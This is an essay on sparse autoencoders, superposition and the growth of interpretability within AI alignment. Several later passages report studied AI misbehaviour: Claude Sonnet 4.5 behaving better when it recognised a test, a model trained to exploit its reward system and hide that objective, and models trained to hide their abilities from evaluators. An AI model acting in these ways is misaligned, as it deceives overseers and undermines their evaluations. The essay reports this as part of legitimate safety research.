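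The SAE probes also tended to do worse than linear probes when the test text differed from the training text, for example by being in another language. One probe, for detecting the phrase "living room", used one latent that responded to living rooms and another that responded to materials for scientific experiments. The SAE's latents represented meaningful concepts, but the probe still included some that happened to match the training data. Keeping only the most relevant of eight latents improved the scores on two of three such tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052.

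These results are harder to dismiss because two of the five researchers had developed SAEs themselves. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda had helped build Gemma Scope, and Rajamanoharan had also designed two of the main SAE variants. However, the study covers two models, and most of its tests use only the last token of each text. It also measures detection, so it doesn't show whether SAEs are better at changing what a model does.

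AxBench, a benchmark published in January 2025 by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues at Stanford, tested both uses. It took 500 concepts from descriptions of Gemma Scope's latents, a choice that should have favoured SAEs. The steering test measured how well each method could make Gemma 2 mention a concept while following an unrelated instruction. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and how fluently it read. The benchmark combined these scores with a harmonic mean, so an answer that repeated the concept but ignored the instruction got zero overall.

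Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89 on average, compared with about 0.17 for SAE latents. The difference-in-means method, which subtracts the average activation without a concept from the average with it, scored about 0.24. It was much better than SAEs at detecting concepts, scoring about 0.94 compared with 0.70 on the same scale that Kantamneni and colleagues used.

Part of the steering gap came from choosing the wrong latents. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov showed later in 2025 that a latent that responds to a concept often does little to make the model write about it. Selecting latents by their effect on the output instead improved steering two- to threefold and made it competitive with some methods that learn from labelled examples. SAEs can therefore steer better than AxBench's results suggested, but still not better than a prompt.

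Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist and co-author of AxBench, had worked on a similar critique before SAEs became popular. In 2023 he, Jing Huang and others tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They checked whether a neuron activated on all the texts that matched its description and on no others, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model handled the concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence scores had many errors, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described. The same checks apply to SAE latents. These results, together with the finding that SAEs trained on random networks get similar interpretability scores, gave researchers much less reason to trust a convincing label.

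### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

The most influential institutional response came in March 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released Gemma Scope, announced that it would give fundamental research on SAEs lower priority. The team had tried to detect harmful requests to a chat model, including disguised ones. Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of text not seen in training. SAE probes did clearly worse on unfamiliar text, and retraining the SAEs on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

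The team concluded that improving SAEs further was unlikely to be the best use of its time, but it didn't claim they were useless and expected to keep using them where they helped. Nine months after the announcement, it released Gemma Scope 2, which gave newcomers more material for studying SAEs.

In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues described their new approach in a forum post called *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had given up complete reverse engineering of models as their main goal. They now began with a problem that mattered for making advanced AI safe, chose a smaller task that would show whether they were making progress, and tried the simplest method first. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is lying, for example, would first question it and train a probe, and use an SAE only if these didn't work. One of their examples was Anthropic's safety testing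 of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers edited activations to make the model less likely to behave as though it were being tested.

This was a large change for people who had joined to explain networks completely, although the new programme still needed people who could read and edit activations. Researchers who criticised the results were often people whom the results had drawn into the field. Joshua Engels, who had co-led the SAE probing study while at MIT, was at DeepMind by then and co-wrote the post.

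### The case for SAEs as a tool for discovery

The best reply to these results is that researchers tested SAEs on the wrong task. A linear probe can only detect a concept that someone has already chosen, whereas an SAE can suggest new ones. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues accepted the negative results about known concepts but argued that they had little bearing on using SAEs to discover unknown ones.

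The same group had a working example, a method that uses SAEs to find patterns in text. To learn what makes readers click on a headline, for instance, the researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of many headlines and find the latents that best predict clicks. A language model then describes what those latents respond to, and the researchers check the descriptions against new headlines. Across several real datasets, this method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as competing methods. This is good evidence that SAEs can suggest ideas, but alignment researchers want to find unknown concepts in a model's own reasoning, where checking the answer is harder than it is for patterns in text.

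The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues covers enough work to provide a rough test of the reply, and it supports the reply's concession about known concepts. In one comparison, researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. Difference-in-means applied directly to the activations scored 84.5, while the SAE version scored 42.3. The reviewers caution that the two methods edited different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. Some studies found that SAE probes beat ordinary ones at text classification, but the apparent advantage shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues gave the ordinary probes a better way to combine information from many tokens.

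The survey gives less support to the claim about discovery. Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that a reusable vocabulary of latents can help people explore beyond a fixed prediction task, but the steering and classification comparisons both start with a known target. To test discovery fairly, researchers would need to hide a surprising behaviour in a model and have some investigators look for it with an SAE and others with the best alternative tools, all without a hint about where to look.

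Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to look for mislabelled examples and misleading patterns in their datasets. The latents revealed such problems, but the team then got similar results with simple methods that didn't use SAEs. Discovery is therefore a more promising use for SAEs than detection, though researchers still have to compare SAEs with simpler methods.

### The essay against superposition

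Both sides in all these disputes could still accept superposition, since the problem could be real even if the method for solving it was flawed. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues went further, reporting in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons described a model's computation as sparsely as SAEs did. The lead researchers had also led AxBench. The team used the result to trace circuits through neurons without first training a second network.

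On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its original evidence. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, had co-written *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. His main claim, which he presents as a working hypothesis, is that most neurons group related things, and that people missed the relation because their tools were poor or they gave up too early.

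Cammarata began by looking again at the images that activate the neuron and asking what they had in common. Within seconds, he decided that it detects V shapes, which appear in both a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. Olah and colleagues had found no common factor in 2020, but they had compared objects and their parts. Cammarata suggests describing what a neuron responds to without naming objects.

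Cammarata also returned to a circuit that *Zoom In* had used to introduce superposition. A car detector in InceptionV1 seemed to pass its information to several neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. In 2020 he and Olah interpreted this as the network storing information about the car across the dog neurons, in a combination that later neurons could read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads it. If he is right, the example lacks the step that would make the storage useful, and he knows of no other published circuit that has it.

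For a broader test, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep networks learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he says 99–100% of those in the new version's last layer are. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that small networks had broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. Superposition would suggest that small networks instead mix unrelated things because they lack space.

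A readable new network doesn't prove that the old one contained no superposition, since the changes to the architecture might have removed it. Cammarata therefore retrained the original design and watched its least readable neurons develop. He reports that each first responded to one thing and then to something similar, a pattern he calls recursive generalisation. In a language model, for instance, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

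### What the percentages measure

The essay's figures for language models attracted the most attention. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, even by its most generous measure. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now estimates, using newer AI tools, that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, he and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job and about 7% have two related ones. They don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

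The GPT-2 result depends much more on what counts as one meaning than on the sample size. With 500 neurons, chance alone would usually move a figure of 70% by no more than about four percentage points. The newsletter thezvi pointed out that the earlier figure of 1.7% and the later one of 90% are not directly comparable, because the model, the tools and the standard all changed.

Counting poles also raises the figure. In many recent models, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and Cammarata's team considered each sign separately. A neuron that responds to boats when positive and to tax law when negative would count as two poles that each respond to one thing, though most researchers in 2022 would have called the neuron polysemantic.

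Weak activations matter too. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around Trump. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He considers these related offshoots and says the percentages change depending on how far down the scale one looks. He also advises readers not to rely too much on any single score.

IBTimes UK reports that Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought Cammarata had defined a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him. The objection is serious because a determined reader can find a common thread in almost any set of examples. One neuron that usually responded to "pr" also responded to strings of encoded characters and to some Bengali. Cammarata decoded the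 strings, translated the Bengali, and found words beginning with "pr". That explanation makes a specific prediction that could have failed. It's much harder to know what would count against another of his descriptions, "a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase turns out to work better". A useful control would be to mix examples from two unrelated neurons and see how often the same tools still find a single meaning.

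Nanda's other worry, according to Hindustan Times, is that even if every neuron has a reasonable label, neurons might do something dangerous in combination that none of the labels would suggest. A safety claim needs an account of what the neurons do together, and having 90% of the individual labels doesn't provide one.

The essay's evidence also doesn't fully support its conclusion about superposition. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all write to a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions, where at most 1,600 directions can be at right angles. If most of the neurons represent different things, the model stores far more features than the stream has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. This is superposition as Elhage and colleagues defined it. Clean neurons would mean that MLP layers don't need untangling, and would remove the best-known reason to believe in superposition. But they wouldn't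 show that it is absent from the residual stream, where Anthropic and many others trained their SAEs.

### Tests since October 2026

Goodfire published technical results on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They switched off the 92.2% of neurons with the weakest activations among those the model used for each token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They then used AI agents to describe what single neurons did. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict the neuron's strong activations token by token, well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

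These tests are more demanding than collecting labels, because a wrong description would not predict the neuron's behaviour. The 95% figure is the least impressive, since random text is easy to rule out. Lamsiyah and colleagues give their highest rating only to descriptions that also pass tests with deliberately similar but wrong examples. Tigges and colleagues make a more modest claim than Cammarata's title. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, including one that usually responds to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes, but argue that most have few enough roles to describe.

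On 28 November, a pseudonymous group repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). They fixed the loss increase at 2.9% and counted the neurons each model needed. Within each family of ordinary models, larger versions needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
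|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A person can't read an explanation that needs 286,000 neurons for a single token, even if every neuron has a clear label. The group also found that Goodfire's model looked less sparse when they counted a set of neurons that Goodfire had left untouched and that are active for every token. With those neurons included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons by Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8%. This usefully corrects the sparsity claim, but it comes from a forum post by unknown researchers, who had not yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have a single function.

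*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, was more favourable to neurons. It looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activated for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. These inputs share only an answer containing "John", which the neuron adds. In the study's samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% of cases or fewer. This measure could miss a neuron that did different jobs in different contexts.

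Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, and their results resembled the earlier ones for SAEs. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons did help an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model through further training. If that result holds up, neurons may compete with SAEs at discovery too, and unlike SAEs, they need no separate training.

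None of this shows what happens outside the texts that researchers used. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomed Goodfire's work but wrote that the field originally aimed to anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. A neuron's description may predict its activations on ordinary text but fail on the unusual inputs that matter most for safety.

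### What researchers did next

The number of people submitting interpretability research and the number of SAE studies in the survey both kept growing after the negative results of early 2025. But these totals don't show whether the same people stayed, because newcomers may have replaced those who left. AI-generated papers make the recent figures even harder to interpret.

The careers of people who worked on superposition and SAEs show more directly what happened, at least for well-known researchers.

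| Researcher | Earlier work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Sharkey | Conjecture's 2022 report on SAEs | Splitting a model's weights into simple parts, at Apollo Research and then Goodfire |
| Hoagy Cunningham | The first full paper on SAEs | Using a model's activations to detect misuse, at Anthropic |
| Joseph Bloom | SAEs for GPT-2 and the SAELens library | Detecting models that hide their abilities, at the UK's AI Security Institute |
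| Leo Gao | SAEs for GPT-4 | Training models in which most weights are zero, at OpenAI |
| Tom McGrath | An exact solution of the two-feature toy model | Interpreting neurons, at Goodfire |
| Joshua Engels | SAE probes, at MIT | Pragmatic interpretability, at Google DeepMind |

All six kept studying the insides of models but moved some or all of their effort to other methods. Cunningham, for example, helped introduce SAEs and later worked on the sort of probe that had outperformed them. Skills learned on SAEs seem to have transferred easily, since nearly all these methods involve reading activations, changing them and checking the effect.

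Their employers made similar changes. In December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term plan to break models down completely into understandable parts. It now gives more attention to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He says this is partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and partly because Anthropic needs to investigate real cases of misbehaviour. The team could start this work without first resolving the dispute about SAEs.

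Start-ups gave researchers another way to stay in the field. IBTimes UK reports that investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February 2026. Its staff work on several competing methods, so the company and its researchers can carry on if one fails. Dan Balsam, its chief technology officer, expects that no single tool will win, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He would use one method for the residual stream, study MLP layers more or less as they are, and split up the weights to explain attention.

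Observers disagree about how unhappy researchers were in the meantime. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the field as "confused and miserable" in 2024 and 2025, before it gave up on finding one correct technique and became exciting again. This is one commentator's impression, and the growth in submissions suggests that many people kept working, though some did lose hope. According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Cammarata's earlier interpretability work left him pessimistic about its prospects, but he later returned to argue that the original approach had been right.

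A result can attract people while experts are still arguing about whether it is true, and the reception of his essay also suggests who might enter next. thezvi collected enthusiastic reactions from people at OpenAI who don't work on interpretability, one of whom thought it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Interpretability researchers, including Gao, were much calmer. The same difference may have existed in 2023, when specialists could see the limits of a one-layer model more easily than students could.

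The evidence is weakest for the people this question is mostly about, who joined the field in 2023 or 2024 and wrote one or two papers. The researchers in the table were already prominent, and their employers had reasons to keep them. A student who left for a software job after a disappointing SAE project would look the same in the publication record as one who now does confidential work at an AI company. A useful follow-up could check how many first authors of the 143 papers submitted to the 2024 workshop were still publishing on interpretability two years later, and compare them with first authors from another workshop at the same conference.

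## Whether alignment grew or only interpretability

Most of the best-known SAE researchers kept studying the insides of models after the disputes of 2025. That helped interpretability, but alignment as a whole gained only if the people drawn into interpretability would otherwise have worked outside alignment. Some of them might have joined another part of alignment, and others may have no interest in alignment.

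### Where new interpretability researchers come from

Suppose interpretability gains 100 researchers in three years. Forty come from physics or software and would never have worked on alignment otherwise. Thirty would have tested models for dangerous abilities or worked on another alignment problem. The other thirty enjoy the science and don't think much about alignment. Interpretability has grown by 100 people and alignment by 40, while the other branches of alignment have 30 fewer than they would have had. If the split were 10, 80 and 10, the count of interpretability researchers would be the same, but alignment would have grown by only 10.

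People diverted from other alignment work are the hardest to count, because most of them never held another alignment job. Career histories show only those who switched after starting, so they miss a student who would have joined an evaluation team but chose to work on SAEs instead.

Application records would be more informative. If an interpretability mentor at MATS had ten places and twenty good applicants, someone could compare those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. If most of the rejected applicants went into evaluations or another branch of alignment, interpretability was mainly competing with those branches for people. If most went back to software or physics, interpretability was bringing new people into alignment. Following the successful applicants for a few more years would show how many later moved to other alignment work.

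Motives are harder to establish, since anyone applying to a safety programme has a reason to say they care about safety. Researchers' choices after alignment funding ends would be better evidence. Nobody appears to have published either comparison, so the available evidence is head counts and a few individual careers.

### Head counts by research area

The September 2025 tally of safety organisations comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He estimated that full-time technical AI safety staff had grown from about 300 in 2022 to about 600, and non-technical staff, in areas such as policy and advocacy, from about 100 to 500. AI safety is broader than alignment because it also covers deliberate misuse, but there seems to be no comparable count for alignment alone.

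Interpretability groups employ 122 of the 604 technical staff at active organisations, or 20%. Even if all 122 had arrived since 2022, they would make up only about two fifths of the increase in technical staff, so most of the growth came from other areas. Growth was fastest in policy and advocacy, where SAEs are very unlikely to have drawn people in.

Interpretability's share has probably risen, though. Of the 604 technical staff, 361 work at organisations founded by the end of 2022, and 57 of those 361 (16%) are at interpretability groups. The other 243 work at newer organisations, with 65 (27%) at interpretability groups and 100 (41%) at evaluation groups. This comparison uses each organisation's size in 2025, so it misses any change in what the older ones work on.

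The shares also depend on how the tally classifies Anthropic and Google DeepMind, since it gives each organisation a single category. If only 17 of Anthropic's 40 staff worked on interpretability, as in April 2024, interpretability's share would be 16%. If all 40 did, along with half of the 30 at Google DeepMind, it would be 23%. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI thought the field was larger than McAleese's total. The commenter estimated that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 McAleese counted, and said the tally omitted many academics and Chinese groups.

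In 2022, the year of the toy model, McAleese had also fitted a curve to the field's past growth and forecast 484 technical staff in 2025, 120 fewer than he later counted. Interpretability may not explain the difference, even though the figure for interpretability is almost equal to it. The UK's AI Security Institute alone accounts for 50 of the staff, and McAleese may have found organisations in 2025 that he had missed three years earlier.

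Another series of estimates comes from volunteers and contractors who list every active research programme they can find. Their reviews are *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (late 2023), *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025).

| Area | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General mechanistic interpretability | 80? | 100+ | 100–200 |
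| Sparse autoencoders | No separate entry | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| Evaluations of abilities and behaviour | About 63 | 100+ | Split into 12 entries |
| Training models to behave well | About 1,000 | 1,000+ | 500+ |

These are rough guesses at full-time staff, and the question mark is the reviewers' own. They spent an hour or two on each entry and changed the categories from year to year. The first row covered only complete reverse engineering in 2023 but became a catch-all in 2024. The entries also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Leo Gao, for example, appears under both general interpretability and SAEs in 2025.

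Still, the estimates don't suggest that interpretability grew faster than evaluations between 2023 and 2024. They suggest that more people worked on SAEs in 2025, the year Google DeepMind's team gave them lower priority. The last row shows how much any percentage depends on who counts as a safety researcher. If McAleese's total included another 500 people who train models to behave well, interpretability's share would fall from 20% to 11%.

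Interpretability's share of published work is slightly higher. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists outputs by research area, and 202 of the 772 entries (26%) are about interpretability and 183 (24%) about evaluations. SAEs have 44 entries, twice as many as AI control, which is research on getting useful work from a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Small differences mean little, because some papers appear more than once and a member of one listed organisation complained that the titles in its entry were invented.

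Trainees were much more concentrated in interpretability than employed researchers. MATS reports that 52% of the presentations at the end of its winter 2023–24 programme featured interpretability. Some of those projects may not have been mainly about interpretability, and the staff figures are from 2025, but differences in definition alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. By 2026 the programme offered plenty of alternatives. MATS's *Summer 2026* includes a stream on AI control and another for people strong in both philosophy and mathematics. It doesn't show how many people chose each stream, so we can't tell from it whether the balance has changed.

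### Careers that crossed between areas

Several people who worked on superposition or SAEs later moved to other alignment problems. Kshitij Sachan reproduced plots from the toy model in 2022 as a Redwood Research intern. By late 2023, the first shallow review listed him among the people developing Redwood's control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would catch a model that researchers have deliberately made untrustworthy. Redwood made the same move. It published research on circuits and superposition in 2022, and in 2025 McAleese classified its ten staff under AI control.

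Marius Hobbhahn, who repeated the toy model's basic experiments as a doctoral student, now runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. He took part in MATS, which quotes him in its call for applicants as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme. This is unusually direct evidence of what changed his career, and he credits a training programme rather than a paper.

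Apollo began with research on both interpretability and evaluations, and some of its staff combined them. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and Jordan Taylor worked with Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey on the 2024 study on training SAEs to preserve a model's output. Goldowsky-Dill then led work at Apollo on using linear probes to detect strategic deception. Taylor joined Joseph Bloom at the AI Security Institute to look for models that deliberately underperform on tests.

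At Anthropic, the same people often worked on both alignment and interpretability. The website version of the 2025 review, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), lists *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, whose authors include Trenton Bricken, Hoagy Cunningham, Adam Jermyn, Tom Henighan and Samuel Marks. All five had worked on superposition or SAEs. Another author, Jack Lindsey, now leads a team that Arb Research calls "Model Psychiatry".

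Others came to interpretability from elsewhere in alignment. Alex Turner wrote his doctoral thesis on the mathematics of why AI agents might seek power, then developed ways to steer language models by editing their activations. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote an influential list of AI safety problems with Dario Amodei and Chris Olah in 2016, co-founded Transluce. Both would count as new interpretability researchers, although they were already working on safety.

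Evan Hubinger moved from alignment theory into interpretability and back to alignment. In 2020, when he praised *Zoom In*, he was known for theoretical work on deceptive alignment. He later worked on toy networks with Jermyn, and now leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for ways the company's safety measures could fail.

These careers make it seem less likely that the rest of alignment permanently lost researchers to interpretability. Someone who spends two years on SAEs and then tests models for deception brings useful skills to evaluations, even if that work was delayed. But all these people were successful enough for their moves to be public. Trainees who tried interpretability, failed to find a job and left alignment altogether would be a loss, and nobody has counted them.

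### Whether interpretability took too many people

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety courses in France, made the best-known case against the influx in August 2023. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he went through the ways interpretability was supposed to reduce the risks from AI and argued that, for most of them, a more direct method would work better. He also thought too many junior researchers were choosing the subject. He reported that 14 of the 16 research projects at the end of the ARENA course in June 2023 were about interpretability.

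This was before *Towards Monosemanticity*, so Anthropic's SAE results can't explain that figure, though the toy model and Nanda's list of problems may have contributed. ARENA also taught interpretability in detail, so its students were choosing from subjects they had just learned. The first shallow review reached a similar view later that year. It said, with low confidence, that mechanistic interpretability "probably has its share of people by now", but acknowledged that the subject was an excellent way into the field.

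This argument depends less on how many people work in interpretability than on what they would otherwise have done. McAleese counted 122 staff at interpretability groups and only 11 at groups devoted to AI control. If an extra person would be equally productive in either area, moving a few people from interpretability to control might do more good, because the smaller area is more likely to have easy problems left. But his categories don't show everyone working on control. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have control teams, which Arb Research lists separately from their interpretability teams. A new area may also be unable to train twenty beginners at once, while interpretability already had courses, software and mentors.

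Later critics questioned what interpretability could achieve. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that a large network may be too complex to explain in terms of its small parts. They compared this to weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following individual molecules, and preferred studying patterns across the whole network. Lewis Smith and Bilal Chughtai of Google DeepMind's interpretability team raised a problem with detecting deception. A lie depends on what the speaker believes and intends, and nobody knows how to identify beliefs and intentions in a list of a model's computations. A model that plays a liar in a story might activate the same latents as one that is deceiving its user.

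Neel Nanda, who had brought many people into the field, accepted part of the criticism. In May 2025 he wrote that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI, since researchers can't prove that they have found everything in a model. He thought no other known method was reliable enough either, and recommended using interpretability alongside tests of behaviour. His argument supports continuing interpretability research more strongly than it supports half of a training programme choosing it.

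The best-known defence appears in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published in April 2025. He compares interpretability to a test set, the examples that developers hold back from training to check what a model has learned. Training a model to behave well can also teach it to appear well behaved. Findings from inside the model remain an independent check if developers never train on them. The analogy also implies a limit on how developers can use the tools, because each time they adjust the training in response to a finding, the check becomes a little less independent.

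Amodei also argued that the subject suits outsiders. Academics can study many parts of it without huge amounts of computing power, and neuroscientists can collect data from an artificial network much more easily than from a brain. He said interpretability needed "many more" independent and academic researchers. The fact that physicists, coding theorists and biologists took up superposition and SAEs supports his claim that outsiders can do this work. Saphra and Wiegreffe criticise the newcomers for ignoring earlier research but credit them with making interpretability popular.

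Amodei conceded in a footnote that outside respect was far from universal. He described "substantial cultural resistance" in academia and was concerned by reports that a conference had rejected a popular interpretability workshop for poor reasons. Respect for interpretability also doesn't necessarily extend to alignment. A biologist who uses SAEs to study proteins may admire Anthropic's research without having a view on whether AI systems might deceive people.

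The reviewers' lists don't clearly separate alignment research from other interpretability research. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Sparse Coding* includes work on image generators, combined vision and language models, and how models represent grammar in different languages. These papers may help alignment researchers, but their inclusion in a safety review doesn't show that their authors intended to. If a third of the SAE authors had no interest in alignment, the count of 44 outputs would overstate how much effort alignment researchers devoted to the topic.

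People without a safety motive can still be valuable to alignment. For example, AI companies now use probes to detect misuse, and NLP researchers developed probes without alignment researchers having to recruit them.

### Interpretability in safety assessments

Before releasing a major model, developers usually publish an assessment of its abilities and behaviour, often called a system card. If critics are right that interpretability has more researchers than its usefulness justifies, it should contribute little to these assessments, but if defenders are right, researchers should be able to use it to answer questions that behavioural tests can't.

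Anthropic's September 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest case in the defenders' favour. The model sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers compared SAE latents at different stages of training and found that some related to fake or suspicious content had become more active in the test scenarios. When they suppressed these latents, along with directions found by contrasting pairs of prompts, and repeated the tests, the model behaved badly more often in some of them.

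The result suggests that part of the good behaviour depended on recognising the test. This possibility had first made alignment researchers want to look inside models. The evidence is not conclusive, because suppressing a latent can also disrupt other things the model does.

Researchers have also used SAEs in a controlled exercise. For a study of hidden objectives published in March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed. Amodei cites the exercise as practical experience with interpretability tools. But the successful teams also had the training data, so their success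 doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

In June 2025, researchers at OpenAI used an SAE to study why training a model on bad advice in one subject can make it behave badly in others. They compared latents before and after this training and found one linked to morally questionable characters in text. Raising it made a normal model misbehave, and lowering it made the badly trained model behave better. The team included Dan Mossing, who had earlier worked on the toy model, and Aleksandar Makelov, who had worked on SAEs. The study produced a possible early warning sign that developers could monitor, though it was not part of a decision to release a model.

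Two of these three examples relied on comparing a model at different stages of its training. Arb Research estimates that 10 to 30 people specialise in such comparisons, known as model diffing. Model diffing is attractive because further training changes most of a model's weights only slightly, so researchers have much less to explain than if they studied the whole model. Because they don't know beforehand what has changed, a ready-made list of latents is more useful than a probe for one chosen concept.

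Continuous monitoring needs a method that takes less compute. In January 2026, Google DeepMind's researchers described probes that detect misuse of its Gemini models, and reported that their work had informed probes now running on models the public uses. A probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. It can also target one known danger, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, and linear probes had beaten SAEs on this kind of task. János Kramár, Joshua Engels, Arthur Conmy and Nanda, who wrote the paper with others, had all worked on SAEs before.

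Anthropic used other methods in its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, including attribution graphs and an activation oracle. An attribution graph traces how latents influence one another as a model produces an answer. In Amodei's example, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" activates a latent for Texas, which combines with one for capitals to produce "Austin". An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations.

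| Method | Example of use | Relation to SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Detecting misuse of Gemini | Older; from NLP and machine learning |
| Directions from contrasting prompts | Making Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of tests | Separate |
| SAE latents | Finding what changed during training | Direct use |
| Attribution graphs | Tracing unexpected answers from Claude Opus 4.6 | Built on transcoders, which resemble SAEs |
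| Activation oracles | Asking what Claude Opus 4.6 was representing | Separate |

Researchers thus use SAEs and related methods mainly to investigate things they don't yet understand, and probes for routine monitoring. Companies still decide whether a model is too dangerous to release mostly by how it behaves in tests. Interpretability does look overstaffed relative to its influence on those decisions. But much of the staff was hired to prepare for models that can fool such tests, and the Sonnet 4.5 result suggests that this problem has begun.

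The methods have also failed on problems that matter. In December 2025, Taylor, Bloom and others at the AI Security Institute reported a game in which one team trained models to hide their abilities and another tried to identify those models. The second team couldn't do so reliably, even with access to the models' activations. Amodei had set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. The company's interpretability team has since given up trying to break models down completely. The goal didn't strictly require that, but Anthropic now looks unlikely to meet it in time.

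Segerie's criticism is therefore more convincing about trainees than about the field as a whole. A fifth of technical staff is not clearly too large a share for one of the few approaches that might expose a model's deception. But when half of a programme's presentations or nearly all of a course's projects involve interpretability, trainees probably chose it more because it was easy to get into than because of what they thought alignment needed.

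### If alignment researchers lost interest

In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that if most alignment researchers stopped believing in mechanistic interpretability, many people in the field might leave, while others would probably continue out of scientific curiosity and a belief that people should understand the tools they use. They had reason to consider this, since they cite three critiques from alignment researchers in 2023, including Segerie's.

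The prediction also suggests a way to tell researchers' motives apart. Those who came for alignment should leave for whatever now looks more useful, and those who came for the science should stay. Events since 2025 have tested this only weakly. Alignment researchers lost confidence in SAEs and in complete reverse engineering, but companies and governments wanted probes, model audits and ways to detect deception, so researchers who cared mainly about safety could change methods without leaving interpretability. Arb Research estimated that by the end of 2025, 30 to 60 people worked in the new category of pragmatic interpretability and 10 to 50 in lie detection.

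Interpretability may have become less dependent on alignment. Goodfire's investors expect a commercial return, and biologists and NLP researchers have their own reasons to use the tools. If alignment researchers turned away altogether, the field might lose many of its most experienced people, but other researchers might still publish more interpretability papers a year than the whole field did in 2023.
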